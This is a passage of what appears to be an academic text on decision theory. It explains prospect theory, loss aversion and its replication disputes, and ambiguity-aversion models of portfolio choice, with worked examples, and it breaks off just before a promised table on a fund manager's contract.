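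Kahneman and Tversky also asked 70 people to imagine that they had just received 1,000 and could either take another 500 or accept an even chance of another 1,000. They asked 68 others to imagine that they had received 2,000 and had to either lose 500 or accept an even chance of losing 1,000. Counting the initial sum, both groups were choosing between 1,500 for sure and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. In the first group 84% took the sure amount, but in the second 69% gambled. If people cared only about final wealth, the two groups should have chosen alike.

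### Editing, values and weights

Kahneman and Tversky explained these choices with a theory in which a person decides in two steps. She first edits the options into a simpler form. She codes each outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, usually what she has now. She may also combine the chances of identical outcomes, set aside the part of a payoff she is sure to get, round awkward numbers and drop whatever the options share. Dropping the shared part explains why people ignored the first stage of the game.

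She then scores each edited option. An option with a chance p of outcome x and a chance q of outcome y, and otherwise nothing, has the score

π(p)·v(x) + π(q)·v(y).

Here v gives the value of a gain or loss, and π gives the decision weight that replaces a probability. If the outcomes are all gains or all losses, the investor treats the smallest one as certain and applies π only to the difference in value between it and a larger one. Decision weights don't measure belief, so someone can know that a coin is fair and still give heads a weight below one half.

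Kahneman and Tversky inferred the shape of v from people's choices. Of 68 people, 82% preferred a gamble with a 25% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 2,000 to one with a single 25% chance of 6,000. All three chances have the same weight, so v(4,000) + v(2,000) must exceed v(6,000), which means that each further gain adds less value. When the amounts were losses, 70% of 64 people preferred the single 25% chance of losing 6,000, which implies that each further loss also hurts less.

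Kahneman and Tversky also made v steeper for losses than for gains. This property, called loss aversion, had less direct support in 1979 than the rest of the theory. None of the problems above mixes gains with losses in one gamble. Their main argument for it was that most people dislike an even chance of winning or losing the same amount, and dislike it more as the stakes rise.

Rare events show that π differs from probability. A person who prefers a 0.1% chance of 5,000 to a sure 5 must have π(0.001)·v(5,000) > v(5). Because the value of gains diminishes, v(5) is more than a thousandth of v(5,000), so π(0.001) must be greater than 0.001. The small Allais problem says something about larger probabilities. Its two majority choices imply

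v(2,400) > π(0.66)·v(2,400) + π(0.33)·v(2,500)

and

π(0.33)·v(2,500) > π(0.34)·v(2,400).

Combining them gives π(0.66) + π(0.34) < 1. The weights of two probabilities that sum to one can therefore sum to less than one, which makes certain outcomes especially appealing.

### Why Tversky and Kahneman changed the weights

Weighting each probability separately can make a worse option look better. A 10% chance of $100 dominates a 5% chance of $100 plus another 5% chance of $99, because the split option never pays more and sometimes pays $1 less. But on the curve that Tversky and Kahneman later estimated, a 10% chance has a weight of 0.186 and a 5% chance a weight of 0.132, so the two 5% chances have a higher total weight than the single 10% chance. With a value function of v(x) = x^0.88, the split option therefore scores 15.1 and the single 10% chance only 10.7.

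The 1979 theory dealt with this by assuming that people notice and discard dominated options while editing. That is reasonable when the comparison is obvious, but investors face a bigger problem because a stock has many possible returns. If a hundred different returns each have a 1% chance and a weight of 0.055, the weights add up to 5.5. The formula would then rate a fund with a hundred slightly different gains far above a sure gain larger than any of them.

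Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, adopted a solution that the economists John Quiggin and David Schmeidler had developed in the 1980s. In cumulative prospect theory, a gain's weight is

w(chance of at least this gain) − w(chance of a larger gain).

For losses, the calculation starts from the worst outcome instead. In the split option, the $100 prize has a weight of w(0.05) = 0.132, and the $99 prize has a weight of w(0.10) − w(0.05) = 0.055. The total is 0.186, the same as for an unsplit 10% chance. The split option now scores slightly below the original, at 10.69 against 10.72, which is correct because it replaces half of the 10% chance of $100 with a chance of $99.

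With this change, an outcome's weight depends on its rank as well as its probability. The function w rises steeply near 0 and 1 and is flatter in between, so the best and worst outcomes get more weight than equally likely ones in the middle.

### The 1992 estimates

To measure the curves, Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students with no special training in decision theory. In three one-hour sessions, a computer asked each student to choose between gambles and a series of sure amounts. It used the answers to find the sure amount the student considered as good as each gamble. Each student received $25 regardless of their choices.

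The value function was

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25·(−x)^0.88 for losses.

The coefficient 2.25 is λ, the measure of loss aversion. The weighting function was

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. (The original article writes δ for the loss parameter.) All of these numbers are medians of the estimates for individual students. They give the following weights:

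| Probability | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for a gain | 0.055 | 0.186 | 0.421 | 0.712 | 0.912 |
| Weight for a loss | 0.040 | 0.170 | 0.454 | 0.775 | 0.945 |

Now consider a 50:50 bet to win $200 or lose $100. Its average result is a gain of $50. The possible gain has a value of 200^0.88 = 105.9, and the possible loss has a value of −2.25·100^0.88 = −129.5. The score is

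0.421·105.9 − 0.454·129.5 = 44.5 − 58.8 ≈ −14.

The score is below zero, so a person with these parameters refuses the bet. Loss aversion causes the refusal, because with λ = 1 the score would be about +18. Under expected utility, even someone with $100,000 and the extreme risk aversion of A = 30 would accept, because they would deduct only about $3.40 from the bet's average value for its risk.

Under the formula, a person needs a possible gain of about $274 to accept an even chance of losing $100, but the median student asked for only $202. That student would have come close to accepting the $200 bet, so the −14 overstates how much the students disliked it.

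With a weight of 0.055, a 1% chance of a gain counts about five and a half times as much as its probability. A 1% chance of $200 is worth $2 on average. Under the formula, it is worth as much as a sure $7.45, and the median student valued it at $10. This overweighting can make investors want assets with a small chance of a very large return. The effect is less certain for even rarer events, since Tversky and Kahneman warned that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them.

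The students' valuations of gambles on $100 show how risk attitudes change with both the probability and the sign of the outcome:

| Gamble | Average result | Median equivalent sure amount |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | +$5 | +$14 |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | +$95 | +$78 |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 |

The students sought risk when gains were unlikely or losses were likely, and avoided it when gains were likely or losses were unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman called this the fourfold pattern, and 22 of the 25 students showed all four parts.

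The weighting curve also explains why people break the independence axiom. Raising the chance of a gain from 99% to 100% adds 0.088 to its weight, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds only 0.009. This difference is enough to reproduce the majority choices in the small Allais problem, but with the median parameters the formula predicts the wrong choice in Allais's original problem. It makes $5 million worth 4.1 times as much as $1 million, and so gives gamble B a higher value than the sure million. A more sharply curved value function would fix this. The 1992 parameters describe choices over a few hundred dollars, and there is little reason to trust them for life-changing sums.

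Paying people real money doesn't remove the overweighting of small chances. Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment in Beijing by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata, in which students in the best-paid condition earned about three times their normal monthly income in one session. These students still valued a 5% chance of a prize at about three times its expected value. But they showed little of the usual risk aversion when gains were likely. This may be because Kachelmeier and Shehata asked for selling prices, which tend to be higher than the amounts inferred from choices.

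### Unknown probabilities and Ellsberg's choices

The 1979 theory applied to known probabilities. The cumulative version can give a weight W to an event, such as "the ball is black" or "the market falls tomorrow", without first giving it a probability. An event must have at least as much weight as any event it contains. An impossible event has a weight of 0 and a certain event has a weight of 1, but the weights don't have to add up like probabilities.

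This is enough to describe Ellsberg's three-colour problem. Suppose a person gives red a weight of 0.34, black 0.25, "black or yellow" 0.51 and "red or yellow" 0.45. She bets on red rather than black, and on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow", though no probabilities could fit both choices. Losses have their own event weights, so she can avoid ambiguity about gains while seeking it about losses, a pattern that was hard to explain with Ellsberg's rule.

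However, the theory permits these choices without predicting them, since weights in the opposite order would describe someone who prefers the unknown colours. Tversky and Kahneman accept that a person's weighting function may differ between sources of uncertainty. They mention a study by Chip Heath and Tversky in which people preferred betting on events in their own area of expertise to betting on chance devices with matched probabilities, even though the odds of those events were vaguer. An investor could therefore have one set of weights for her own industry and a lower set for foreign stocks.

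Tversky and Kahneman also tested the sure-thing principle by offering 156 money managers bets on d, the change in the Dow Jones index between that day's close and the next.

| Bet | d below 30 | d from 30 to 35 | d above 35 | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 68% |
| II | $25,000 | $0 | $75,000 | 32% |
| III | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 23% |
| IV | $0 | $0 | $75,000 | 77% |

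The managers chose between I and II and then between III and IV. The two options in each pair differ only when d is at least 30, so whoever takes I should take III. But 53% of the managers took I and IV. This is Allais's pattern with unknown probabilities. The natural explanation is that people like the sure $25,000, so ambiguity aversion alone doesn't easily explain these choices.

Ellsberg's challenge and prospect theory still differ in content and in aim. An ambiguity-averse investor might buy a stock if she learned its true odds, but a loss-averse investor could know the odds and still refuse. Ambiguity aversion also doesn't require a reference point, so it can affect someone who cares only about final wealth. Ellsberg thought that a sensible person might reject Savage's axioms on reflection, whereas Tversky and Kahneman meant their theory to describe behaviour, not to recommend it.

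### Do the original choices replicate?

In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), Kai Ruggeri and colleagues gave the 1979 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. They kept the original questions but adjusted the amounts to local currencies. The results replicated for 94% of the questions and for 12 of 13 comparisons between questions, although the effects were often smaller than in 1979.

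So there is little doubt that people make these choices when asked hypothetical questions, but it is less clear how much this supports the whole theory. Other theories can also explain the certainty effect. The 1979 gambles also did not mix gains with losses, so replicating them provides little evidence about the size of λ, which matters most for the $200 bet.

### How strong is loss aversion?

The largest body of evidence on λ is a 2024 meta-analysis by Alexander Brown, Taisuke Imai, Ferdinand Vieider and Colin Camerer. They collected 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955 (95% interval 1.82 to 2.10), somewhat below the 1992 figure. A smaller meta-analysis of risky choices, by Lukasz Walasek, Timothy Mullett and Neil Stewart, put λ at about 1.3.

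The difference matters because, with the other 1992 parameters unchanged, a person refuses the bet to win $200 or lose $100 only if λ is above about 1.7. The bet's value is about −7 when λ = 1.955 and about +11 when λ = 1.3. An average also hides large differences between people, many of whom may not be loss averse at all.

In *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (2018), David Gal and Derek Rucker questioned whether losses generally weigh more than gains. They argued that much of the classic evidence has other explanations. People who demand more to sell a mug than they would pay to buy one may simply be inclined to leave things as they are. The same inclination could explain why people refuse bets in experiments where refusing means doing nothing. Gal and Rucker also pointed to studies with small stakes in which losses had no more effect than gains. They concluded that whether losses weigh more than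 gains depends on the context.

Kellen Mrkva and colleagues responded in 2020 with data from five samples totalling 17,720 people. They found loss aversion, but less of it among people with more knowledge or experience of what they were choosing. The results support the existence of loss aversion, but also part of Gal and Rucker's argument. They also suggest that applying a single λ from student experiments to all investors is risky, since some investors have followed markets for decades.

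### Does an outcome's rank matter?

Douglas Bernheim and Charles Sprenger tested the main change that Tversky and Kahneman made to prospect theory in 1992. Their 2020 experiment used lotteries with three outcomes, X, Y and Z. They raised Y by a few dollars and measured how far Z had to drop for a participant to like the lottery as much as before. The size of that drop showed the weight of Y relative to Z. They then changed X, which altered the ranking of the outcomes but not their probabilities.

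For example, suppose X has a 40% chance and Y and Z have a 30% chance each, with Z the smallest payoff. When X is just above Y, the 1992 weights are 0.164 for Y and 0.466 for Z. Ignoring the slight curve in v, a $5 increase in Y should then offset a $1.76 fall in Z. When X drops just below Y, the weight of Y jumps to 0.318, so the same increase should offset a $3.41 fall, nearly twice as much, even though X has barely changed.

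Bernheim and Sprenger found almost no change. This could not be because people take probabilities at face value, since another of their tests indicated that the weights were not linear. Going back to separate weights for each probability did not work either, because their subjects did not favour dominated options as those weights would imply. Bernheim and Sprenger suggested that people weight each probability separately but also dislike lotteries with many outcomes.

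The decision theorist Peter Wakker, who had helped with the mathematics of the 1992 theory, rejected this conclusion. In *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger (2023)* (2024), a combative note in a long exchange, he mainly objects that the stakes were too small. Changing one outcome by $5 makes two lotteries nearly identical, so subjects may have used a shortcut, such as cancelling the parts that looked the same. Bernheim and Sprenger ran a follow-up with Rebecca Royer in 2022, but Wakker complains that it mostly raised the outcomes and left the differences between them small. Bernheim and Sprenger replied in 2023 that no simple shortcut explains their results.

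Wakker accepts that earlier experiments also found violations of cumulative prospect theory, and that a correct analysis of part of the 2020 data would probably show more. But he objects that Bernheim and Sprenger offer no workable replacement. The lack of a replacement seems a fair reason to keep using the theory for portfolios, where separate weights would give absurd results. But it is not evidence that people respond to rank, and predictions that depend on exact cumulative weights deserve some caution.

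### Preferences or mistakes?

More recently, Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, challenged explanations of why people make these choices by comparing lotteries with riskless payments described in nearly the same way. A lottery consisted of 100 boxes, for instance 90 with $25 and ten with nothing, and the subject received the contents of one box chosen at random. In the riskless version, which Oprea calls a mirror, the subject received the average amount in all the boxes. The mirror of this lottery pays $22.50 for certain, so valuing it at any other amount is a mistake.

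The 184 people in the main experiment made such mistakes in the direction prospect theory predicts. They overvalued mirrors with a few full boxes and undervalued mirrors with many, and the pattern reversed for losses. This fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. Oprea also used sets in which half the boxes held a loss and half held a gain. If the loss is $10, such a mirror pays a positive sum whenever the gain is above $10, but people wanted considerably more before accepting it. This apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong as in lotteries.

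People whose errors with mirrors fit prospect theory more strongly also strayed further from average values in the direction it predicts with lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62. Oprea concludes that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from the difficulty of valuing anything that has several parts. Hard arithmetic didn't seem to be the cause, because using four boxes instead of a hundred made little difference. Students with five times the incentives showed a weaker fourfold pattern in both lotteries and mirrors. Their apparent loss aversion was only 54% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, so a real dislike of losing could explain more of it.

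Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu re-analysed the data in 2025 and argued that the experiment had confused participants. Simonsohn reports on the research blog Data Colada that 75% of them made at least one error on the comprehension questions. About 21% valued a worse option above a better one, for example a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Among the quarter who made no comprehension errors, the median person valued mirrors correctly and still valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

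Careless answers can look like probability weighting. Someone who picks a number at random between $0 and $25 will usually overvalue a 10% chance of $25, which is worth $2.50 on average, and undervalue a 90% chance, which is worth $22.50. Oprea (2025) replied in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the result depends on using medians. Among people who made no comprehension errors, mean valuations of mirrors still differed from the correct values in the direction of prospect theory in every task. Around three quarters of all deviations ran in that direction, and errors in mirrors and lotteries remained strongly correlated. Oprea adds that the comprehension questions were meant to train people, whose errors fell sharply as they worked through the questions.

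Simonsohn (2025), in *“Complexity” 2*, defended the use of medians. A minority of careless people can move the mean a long way without moving the median. Random answers on these scales would also lean towards prospect theory, so the lopsided errors could come from either a shared shortcut or inattention. Both sides agree that experimenters have given too little attention to this kind of error.

Direct choices between two options are less vulnerable to random answers, which push the results towards 50:50 and so could not produce the majorities of 80% or more in the 1979 problems. But studies of direct choices between mirrors and sure amounts have had conflicting results. In an experiment by Wu that Data Colada describes, people took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones when choosing lotteries, but not when choosing mirrors. Oprea cites a 2023 experiment by Ferdinand Vieider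 in which people made nearly the same choices with mirrors as with lotteries.

The complexity explanation therefore has some support, but it is too early to say how much of prospect theory it accounts for. Even if the explanation is right, the theory could still be useful for predicting behaviour. In his *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea denies that his article rejects prospect theory and points out that the theory has always been descriptive. The dispute is over whether an investor who turns down an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 really dislikes the possible loss that much, or would accept the bet if she better understood what it was worth.

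## What ambiguity aversion implies for a portfolio

An investor who cannot settle on one estimate of the average premium needs another way to rank portfolios. Economists who took Ellsberg's choices seriously have proposed several, which differ on whether she should ever stay out of the market.

### Judging by the worst prior

In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility. The investor has a set P of priors, each of which gives a probability to every state of the world. She works out a portfolio's expected utility under each prior and keeps the lowest figure. For a portfolio f that pays f(s) in state s, the score is

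V(f) = min over p in P of Σ p(s)·u(f(s)),

and she picks the portfolio with the highest score. If P contains only one prior, this is subjective expected utility. Ellsberg's own rule is also a special case, with a set of priors built around a best estimate.

Suppose an investor thinks that between one third and two thirds of the balls in an urn are red and the rest are black. She values a bet on either color as if its chance of winning were one third, so whichever color she bets on, she prefers an urn that she knows is half red and half black.

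Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule by weakening the independence axiom. An investor's preference between two options must still hold when each is combined with the same chance of the same sure amount, because a sure amount can't offset ambiguity. Combining two uncertain options can offset it, as when a coin toss decides which colour to bet on. If she likes the two options equally, the theory requires only that she likes the combination at least as much as either one.

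Critics call the maxmin rule paranoid. Epstein and Schneider (2010) answer in *Ambiguity and Asset Markets* that P, the investor's set of priors, need not include every possible one. Even if an urn could hold anywhere from 0 to 100 red balls, she may think only the middle third of that range is worth considering. But this makes P hard to interpret, because a large set could mean that she knows little or that she is very cautious about what she doesn't know.

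### Weights that don't add up to one

Schmeidler also published a related theory in 1989 that replaces the set of priors with a weight ν(E) for each event E, like the weights in cumulative prospect theory. To value an option, the investor starts with its worst outcome and adds each improvement, multiplied by the weight of the event that she does at least that well. Economists call this Choquet expected utility, after the mathematician Gustave Choquet.

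Dow and Werlang (1992), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, applied this theory to an investor with one safe and one uncertain asset. Suppose a share will be worth $125 if the market rises and $85 if it falls, and the safe asset returns nothing. The investor gives each event a weight of 0.4. For a small purchase, risk aversion hardly matters, so the share is worth

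85 + 0.4·(125 − 85) = $101

to her. If she sells the share short, her worst outcome is having to buy it back for $125, and a fall would improve on that by $40. The cost of the short sale is therefore

125 − 0.4·(125 − 85) = $109.

She buys below $101, sells short above $109 and does nothing in between. If both weights were 0.5, the two limits would meet at $105, the only price at which she would want no position. In an earlier working paper, *Uncertainty aversion and the optimal choice of portfolio*, Dow and Werlang (1988) also showed that the no-trade range grows with the investor's aversion to uncertainty. In this example, lowering both weights to 0.3 widens it to between $97 and $113.

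A maxmin investor who puts the chance of a rise between 0.4 and 0.6 would have the same limits. The two theories agree whenever the weights are convex, which means that

ν(A or B) + ν(A and B) ≥ ν(A) + ν(B)

for all events A and B. Weights that break this condition can describe people who seek ambiguity, which maxmin can't do.

### How much stock to hold

Epstein and Schneider use maxmin to calculate the size of the position for an investor with logarithmic utility. She knows the variance σ² of the stock's return, but knows only that the average premium is between m − k and m + k, where m is her best estimate and k is larger the less she trusts it.

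If she puts a fraction w of her wealth into stock, the worst premium for her is m − k. If w is negative, meaning that she has sold stock short, the worst premium is m + k. In both cases her doubt costs her k for each unit of stock she holds or owes, so the score of her portfolio is about

wm − k|w| − w²σ²/2.

Maximising this gives three cases:

- If m > k, she buys stock worth (m − k)/σ² of her wealth.
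- If m < −k, she sells short, with w = (m + k)/σ².
- Otherwise she holds no stock and owes none.

With the earlier figures of m = 5% and σ = 20%, her position depends on k as follows.

| k | Worst premium if she buys | Share of wealth in stock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 125% |
| 3% | 2% | 50% |
| 6% | −1% | 0% |

With k = 3%, she behaves exactly like an expected-utility investor who is sure that the premium is 2%. With k = 6%, she neither buys stock nor sells it short, because she fears a premium of −1% if she buys and 11% if she sells short. An expected-utility investor who was sure that the premium was −1% would instead sell short stock worth a quarter of her wealth.

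Doubt can greatly reduce an investor's stockholding without keeping her out of the market. With the historical US premium of 6.2% and standard deviation of 16.7%, an investor whose k was just the sampling error of about 3.5 points would hold stock worth about 98% of her wealth, compared with 220% if she had no doubt. In this model she leaves the market only if k is at least as large as m, however risk-averse she is.

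### Why buying only a little doesn't help

Unlike the second-order cost of risk, the cost of ambiguity falls only in proportion to the position, just as the reward does. With m = 5%, σ = 20% and k = 6%:

| Share of wealth in stock | Reward | Cost of ambiguity | Cost of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 6% | 2% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.06% | 0.0002% |

In every row, the reward exceeds the penalty for risk but not the penalty for ambiguity. Making the position smaller doesn't make the reward exceed the penalty for ambiguity, so economists call ambiguity "first-order" in this model. Doubling the variance would make an expected-utility investor halve her holding, but no finite variance would make her sell all of it. An increase in k can make an ambiguity-averse investor sell everything, because it lowers the premium she counts on.

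The score has a kink at w = 0. It changes at a rate of m − k as she starts to buy and at a rate of −(m + k) as she starts to sell short. If both rates are negative, zero is her best position.

### Why positions are slow to change

An investor at the kink does not change her holding in response to small pieces of news, which economists call portfolio inertia. With k = 6%, her holding stays at zero when her best estimate of the premium rises from 2% to 5%. An expected-utility investor with the same estimates would increase her holding from 50% to 125% of her wealth.

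Inertia can also occur at positions other than zero. Epstein and Schneider describe an investor who thinks a higher average return would come with higher risk but doesn't know which combination she faces. For instance, the premium might be 3% with a standard deviation of 20%, 6% with a standard deviation of 40%, or somewhere in between, with the variance rising linearly with the premium.

The low premium is worse for her if she holds less than half her wealth in stock, and the high risk is worse if she holds more than half. Holding exactly half is free of ambiguity because every combination then gives her the same expected utility. It is also her best position, and remains so if news lowers both premiums by up to one point or raises them by up to two.

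An ambiguity-averse investor may still hold no stock when bonds are risky too, because the average premium on stocks is ambiguous and, in this example, the average return on bonds isn't. Inflation makes the real return on bonds uncertain, and stocks may do well when bonds do badly. That gives her an extra reason to buy stock, so it takes more doubt about the premium to keep her out.

### Holding some assets and not others

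An ambiguity-averse investor choosing among several uncertain assets may leave some of them out of her portfolio. The table gives an example in which the assets' returns are uncorrelated and the investor forms her doubts about each one separately.

| Asset | m | k | σ | Share if k were 0 | Share with ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic fund | 5% | 2% | 20% | 125% | 75% |
| Foreign fund | 5% | 6% | 20% | 125% | 0% |
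| Employer's stock | 5% | 1% | 40% | 31% | 25% |

An expected-utility investor would treat the two funds alike and put about 11% of her stock holdings into her employer. The ambiguity-averse investor avoids the foreign fund and puts 25% into her employer, because she thinks she knows what to expect from it. This is the pattern that was hard to explain with expected utility, although the calculation leaves out her wages. If returns were correlated, the conditions under which she leaves an asset out would change, but Epstein and Schneider show that she could still hold only some of the assets.

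The model also weakens the case for diversification. Suppose she spreads her money evenly over n companies with independent risks, each with a k of 3%. Her portfolio's variance falls in proportion to 1/n, but her doubt about its average return stays at 3%, because the worst prior puts every company's average return at the bottom of its range at once.

That is a strong assumption. If she thinks one company can be far below her estimate only if the others are close to it, diversification does reduce ambiguity, although more slowly than it reduces variance. In Epstein and Schneider's version, k shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so 25 companies would reduce it from 3% to 0.6%. Sometimes diversification removes ambiguity altogether. If a bank divides a pool of mortgages into two securities and nobody can tell which will get more of the income, an investor who buys equal amounts of both gets the same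 share of the total however it is split.

### Averaging over priors instead

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed the smooth ambiguity model in 2005. Their investor also has several priors in mind, but she gives each prior i a probability qᵢ of being the right one. She scores an option as

Σ qᵢ·φ(EUᵢ),

where EUᵢ is its expected utility under prior i. If φ is a straight line, she is an expected-utility investor. If φ is concave, a prior that makes the option look bad lowers the score by more than an equally good one raises it.

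Epstein and Schneider illustrate this with an urn that is equally likely to contain 75% or 25% blue balls. If winning has a utility of 1, losing has a utility of 0, and φ is the square root, a bet on blue scores ½·√0.75 + ½·√0.25 = 0.683, the same as a bet with a known 46.7% chance of winning. A bet on the other colour has the same score, so the bettor prefers a known 50% chance to a bet on either colour, as in Ellsberg's paradox.

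To see what this means for stocks, suppose she thinks that the premium is equally likely to be 11% or −1%. These are the two ends of the range for m = 5% and k = 6%. Let φ(x) = −e^(−ηx), where η measures her aversion to ambiguity. Under the same logarithmic approximation, her best position is:

| Ambiguity aversion | Share of wealth in stock |
|---|---|
| None | 125% |
| η = 10 | 67% |
| η = 100 | 15% |
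| η = 1,000 | 2% |
| Maxmin | 0% |

She buys less stock as η rises, but she always buys some. When her position is small, the two premiums lead to nearly the same expected utility, and φ is almost linear between the two values. The loss from ambiguity is then about ηk²w²/2, which is second-order, like the loss from risk. Whether she should buy her first dollar of stock therefore depends only on the average premium, as under expected utility. Maxmin is the limit of the smooth model as φ becomes more and more concave.

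In practice the difference may be smaller than it looks. At η = 1,000, being able to buy stock is worth only about 0.04% of her wealth a year, or $40 for someone with $100,000, so a small fixed cost would keep her from buying any. But at η = 10 the benefit is large, and in the smooth model she would need some other reason to own no stock.

### Doubt that looks like risk aversion

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent borrowed another approach from engineers who design control systems to work even if their model of the machine is slightly wrong. In their multiplier model, the investor has one best-guess prior p\* but considers every alternative p. She scores a portfolio as

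min over p of { expected utility under p + θ·R(p‖p\*) }.

R is relative entropy, which measures how far p is from p\*. It is zero when the two are equal and grows as they move apart, so the investor gives less weight to far-fetched alternatives. A lower θ means she trusts her best guess less.

For an investor with logarithmic utility and normally distributed returns, the worst alternative lowers the premium by wσ²/θ. This reduction grows with w, the share of her wealth in stock, whereas in the maxmin model it is always k. With θ = ¼ and σ = 20%, she plans for a premium four percentage points below her estimate if she holds a quarter of her wealth in stock, but only 0.16 points below it if she holds 1%. She therefore buys some stock whenever her best guess of the premium is positive.

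Her doubt adds w²σ²/(2θ) to the ordinary cost of risk. That has the same form as the cost of risk itself, so her best position is

w = m/((1 + 1/θ)σ²).

This is the formula for an expected-utility investor with risk aversion A = 1 + 1/θ. With θ = ¼ she behaves as if A = 5 and puts 31% × 0.8 = 25% of her wealth into stock. Epstein and Schneider note that the match is exact and holds for all choices among ordinary assets, whose payoffs depend on what happens in the world and not on a chance device with stated odds. Even someone who knew all her choices among such assets could not tell whether she doubts her model or just dislikes risk.

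Economists might still find the very high risk aversion needed to match the US equity premium easier to believe if they interpreted most of it as doubt about the odds. But the model predicts no new pattern of investing that could confirm this interpretation.

The multiplier model also can't describe someone who dislikes some kinds of ambiguity more than others. Suppose one urn of 100 red and black balls has at least 40 of each colour and another could have any mix. Most people would presumably rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they had to choose. Since the multiplier investor bets as if she had a single set of probabilities, she can't prefer the first urn for both colours. For the same reason, the model can't explain why someone would avoid foreign stocks just because she knows less about them.

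### The dispute over the smooth model

The smooth model is appealing because it seems to separate what an investor doesn't know, given by the probabilities qᵢ, from how much that bothers her, given by φ. If it does, economists could measure φ in urn experiments and use the result in a model of the stock market. Epstein (2010) argued in *A Paradox for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference* that this is unjustified.

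Epstein added a second urn to Ellsberg's three-colour problem. The main urn holds one red ball and two that are blue or green. A label drawn from the second urn determines those two: both blue for b, both green for g, and one of each for r. A third of the labels are r, and the rest are b or g in an unknown proportion. Someone who dislikes unknown odds should prefer to bet on r rather than b, and on "b or g" rather than "r or g". But a bet on the label is a bet on which prior is right, and the smooth model's axioms require people to follow expected utility for such bets, which rules out making both choices.

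Now suppose there are 90 labels, 30 of them r, and people learn that at least 20 are b and at least 20 are g. A bet on a blue ball should become more attractive to them, since they know more. But by symmetry, they consider b and g equally likely both before and after the news. In Epstein's analysis, the probabilities therefore can't change, so φ must change instead. φ would then depend on the situation rather than being a trait that people carry from urns to stocks.

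Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, replied that Epstein's analysis leaves out people's uncertainty about the mix of labels. Their version has six labels. Two are r, and the other four can be any of five mixes of b and g, each treated as a separate prior. Ambiguity-averse people then make Ellsberg's choices with both urns, and news that there is at least one b and one g rules out two of the five mixes. If φ is the square root and the mixes are equally likely, the news makes a bet on blue worth as much as a known 32.7% chance of winning, up from 31.2%, without any change in φ.

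This answers the example but raises a problem that Epstein had foreseen. If the second urn exists only in someone's mind, nobody can observe her bets on it, and an economist who can always add more states can hardly be proved wrong about those bets. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that the model's predictions about ordinary bets remain testable. Applying φ from urn experiments to the stock market is still a strong assumption, because nobody can see which priors an investor considers.

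The two sides also disagree about diversification. In one example, strangers on opposite sides of the world each fill an urn with an unknown mix of balls, and a coin toss decides which urn you bet on red from. Epstein sees no reason to value the coin toss, since neither urn offsets the other, and the maxmin model gives it no value either. Klibanoff and colleagues think an ambiguity-averse person should welcome it because it halves her exposure to each unknown mix. They cite an experiment by Robin Cubitt, Gijs van de Kuilen and Mukerji that found some evidence of this preference. An investor who spreads her money over many unfamiliar companies does much the same thing, and it seems extreme to say she gains no protection from ambiguity.

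Klibanoff and colleagues add that people can have kinked preferences without being ambiguity averse, and vice versa. Nonparticipation is therefore limited evidence of ambiguity aversion. An investor who stays out of the market may have a kink in her preferences at zero, but loss aversion would also produce one.

### When more ambiguity aversion means more stock

Gollier (2009) proved in *Portfolio Choices and Asset Prices* that ambiguity aversion does not always reduce demand for stock in the smooth model. Most people would expect it to, and it does in all the examples so far.

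This can happen to the earlier investor who links return to risk. Suppose she gives equal probability to a premium of 3% with a standard deviation of 20% and a premium of 6% with a standard deviation of 40%. If she is neutral towards ambiguity, she uses the average premium of 4.5% and the average variance of 0.10, and puts 45% of her wealth into stocks. At that holding, her expected utility is lower under the low-return, low-risk prior, so ambiguity aversion makes her give that prior more weight. Her best holding under that prior is larger, because stocks would be much safer if it were true. As her ambiguity aversion increases, her holding therefore rises from 45% towards 50%.

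Gollier also found conditions that rule this out. One is that she can rank the possible return distributions from worse to better by their likelihood ratios, meaning that a higher return is always stronger evidence for the better distribution. Normal distributions with the same variance but different averages meet this condition, as in the example with premiums of 11% and −1%. Ambiguity about average returns therefore has the expected effect, but it may not if the risk is ambiguous too.

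### Fund managers with bonuses

Portfolio theory usually assumes that the investor's utility is concave in the value of the portfolio. A fund manager's utility often isn't, because she may share in gains above some level without sharing in losses below it. In *Nonconcave Portfolio Choice under Smooth Ambiguity*, Borgonovo, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked out how an ambiguity-averse manager with such a contract would invest while learning about the average return from market prices.

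One method first replaces an ambiguity-averse investor's problem with that of an ambiguity-neutral manager who has a more pessimistic prior. This avoids a known difficulty with smooth preferences, which can lead people to abandon their own earlier plans. The method then solves the manager's problem for each possible prior and finds the prior that corresponds to the investor's ambiguity aversion.

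In their example, the manager receives a fixed payment of 0.02 plus 20% of the fund's value above 1 after ten years. The fund starts at 10 and the safe asset returns 2% a year. The stock's average return is 9% with probability 80% and 3% otherwise. The table shows the probability the manager acts on for the 9% average return. Relative ambiguity aversion measures the curvature of φ the same way A measures the curvature of utility.

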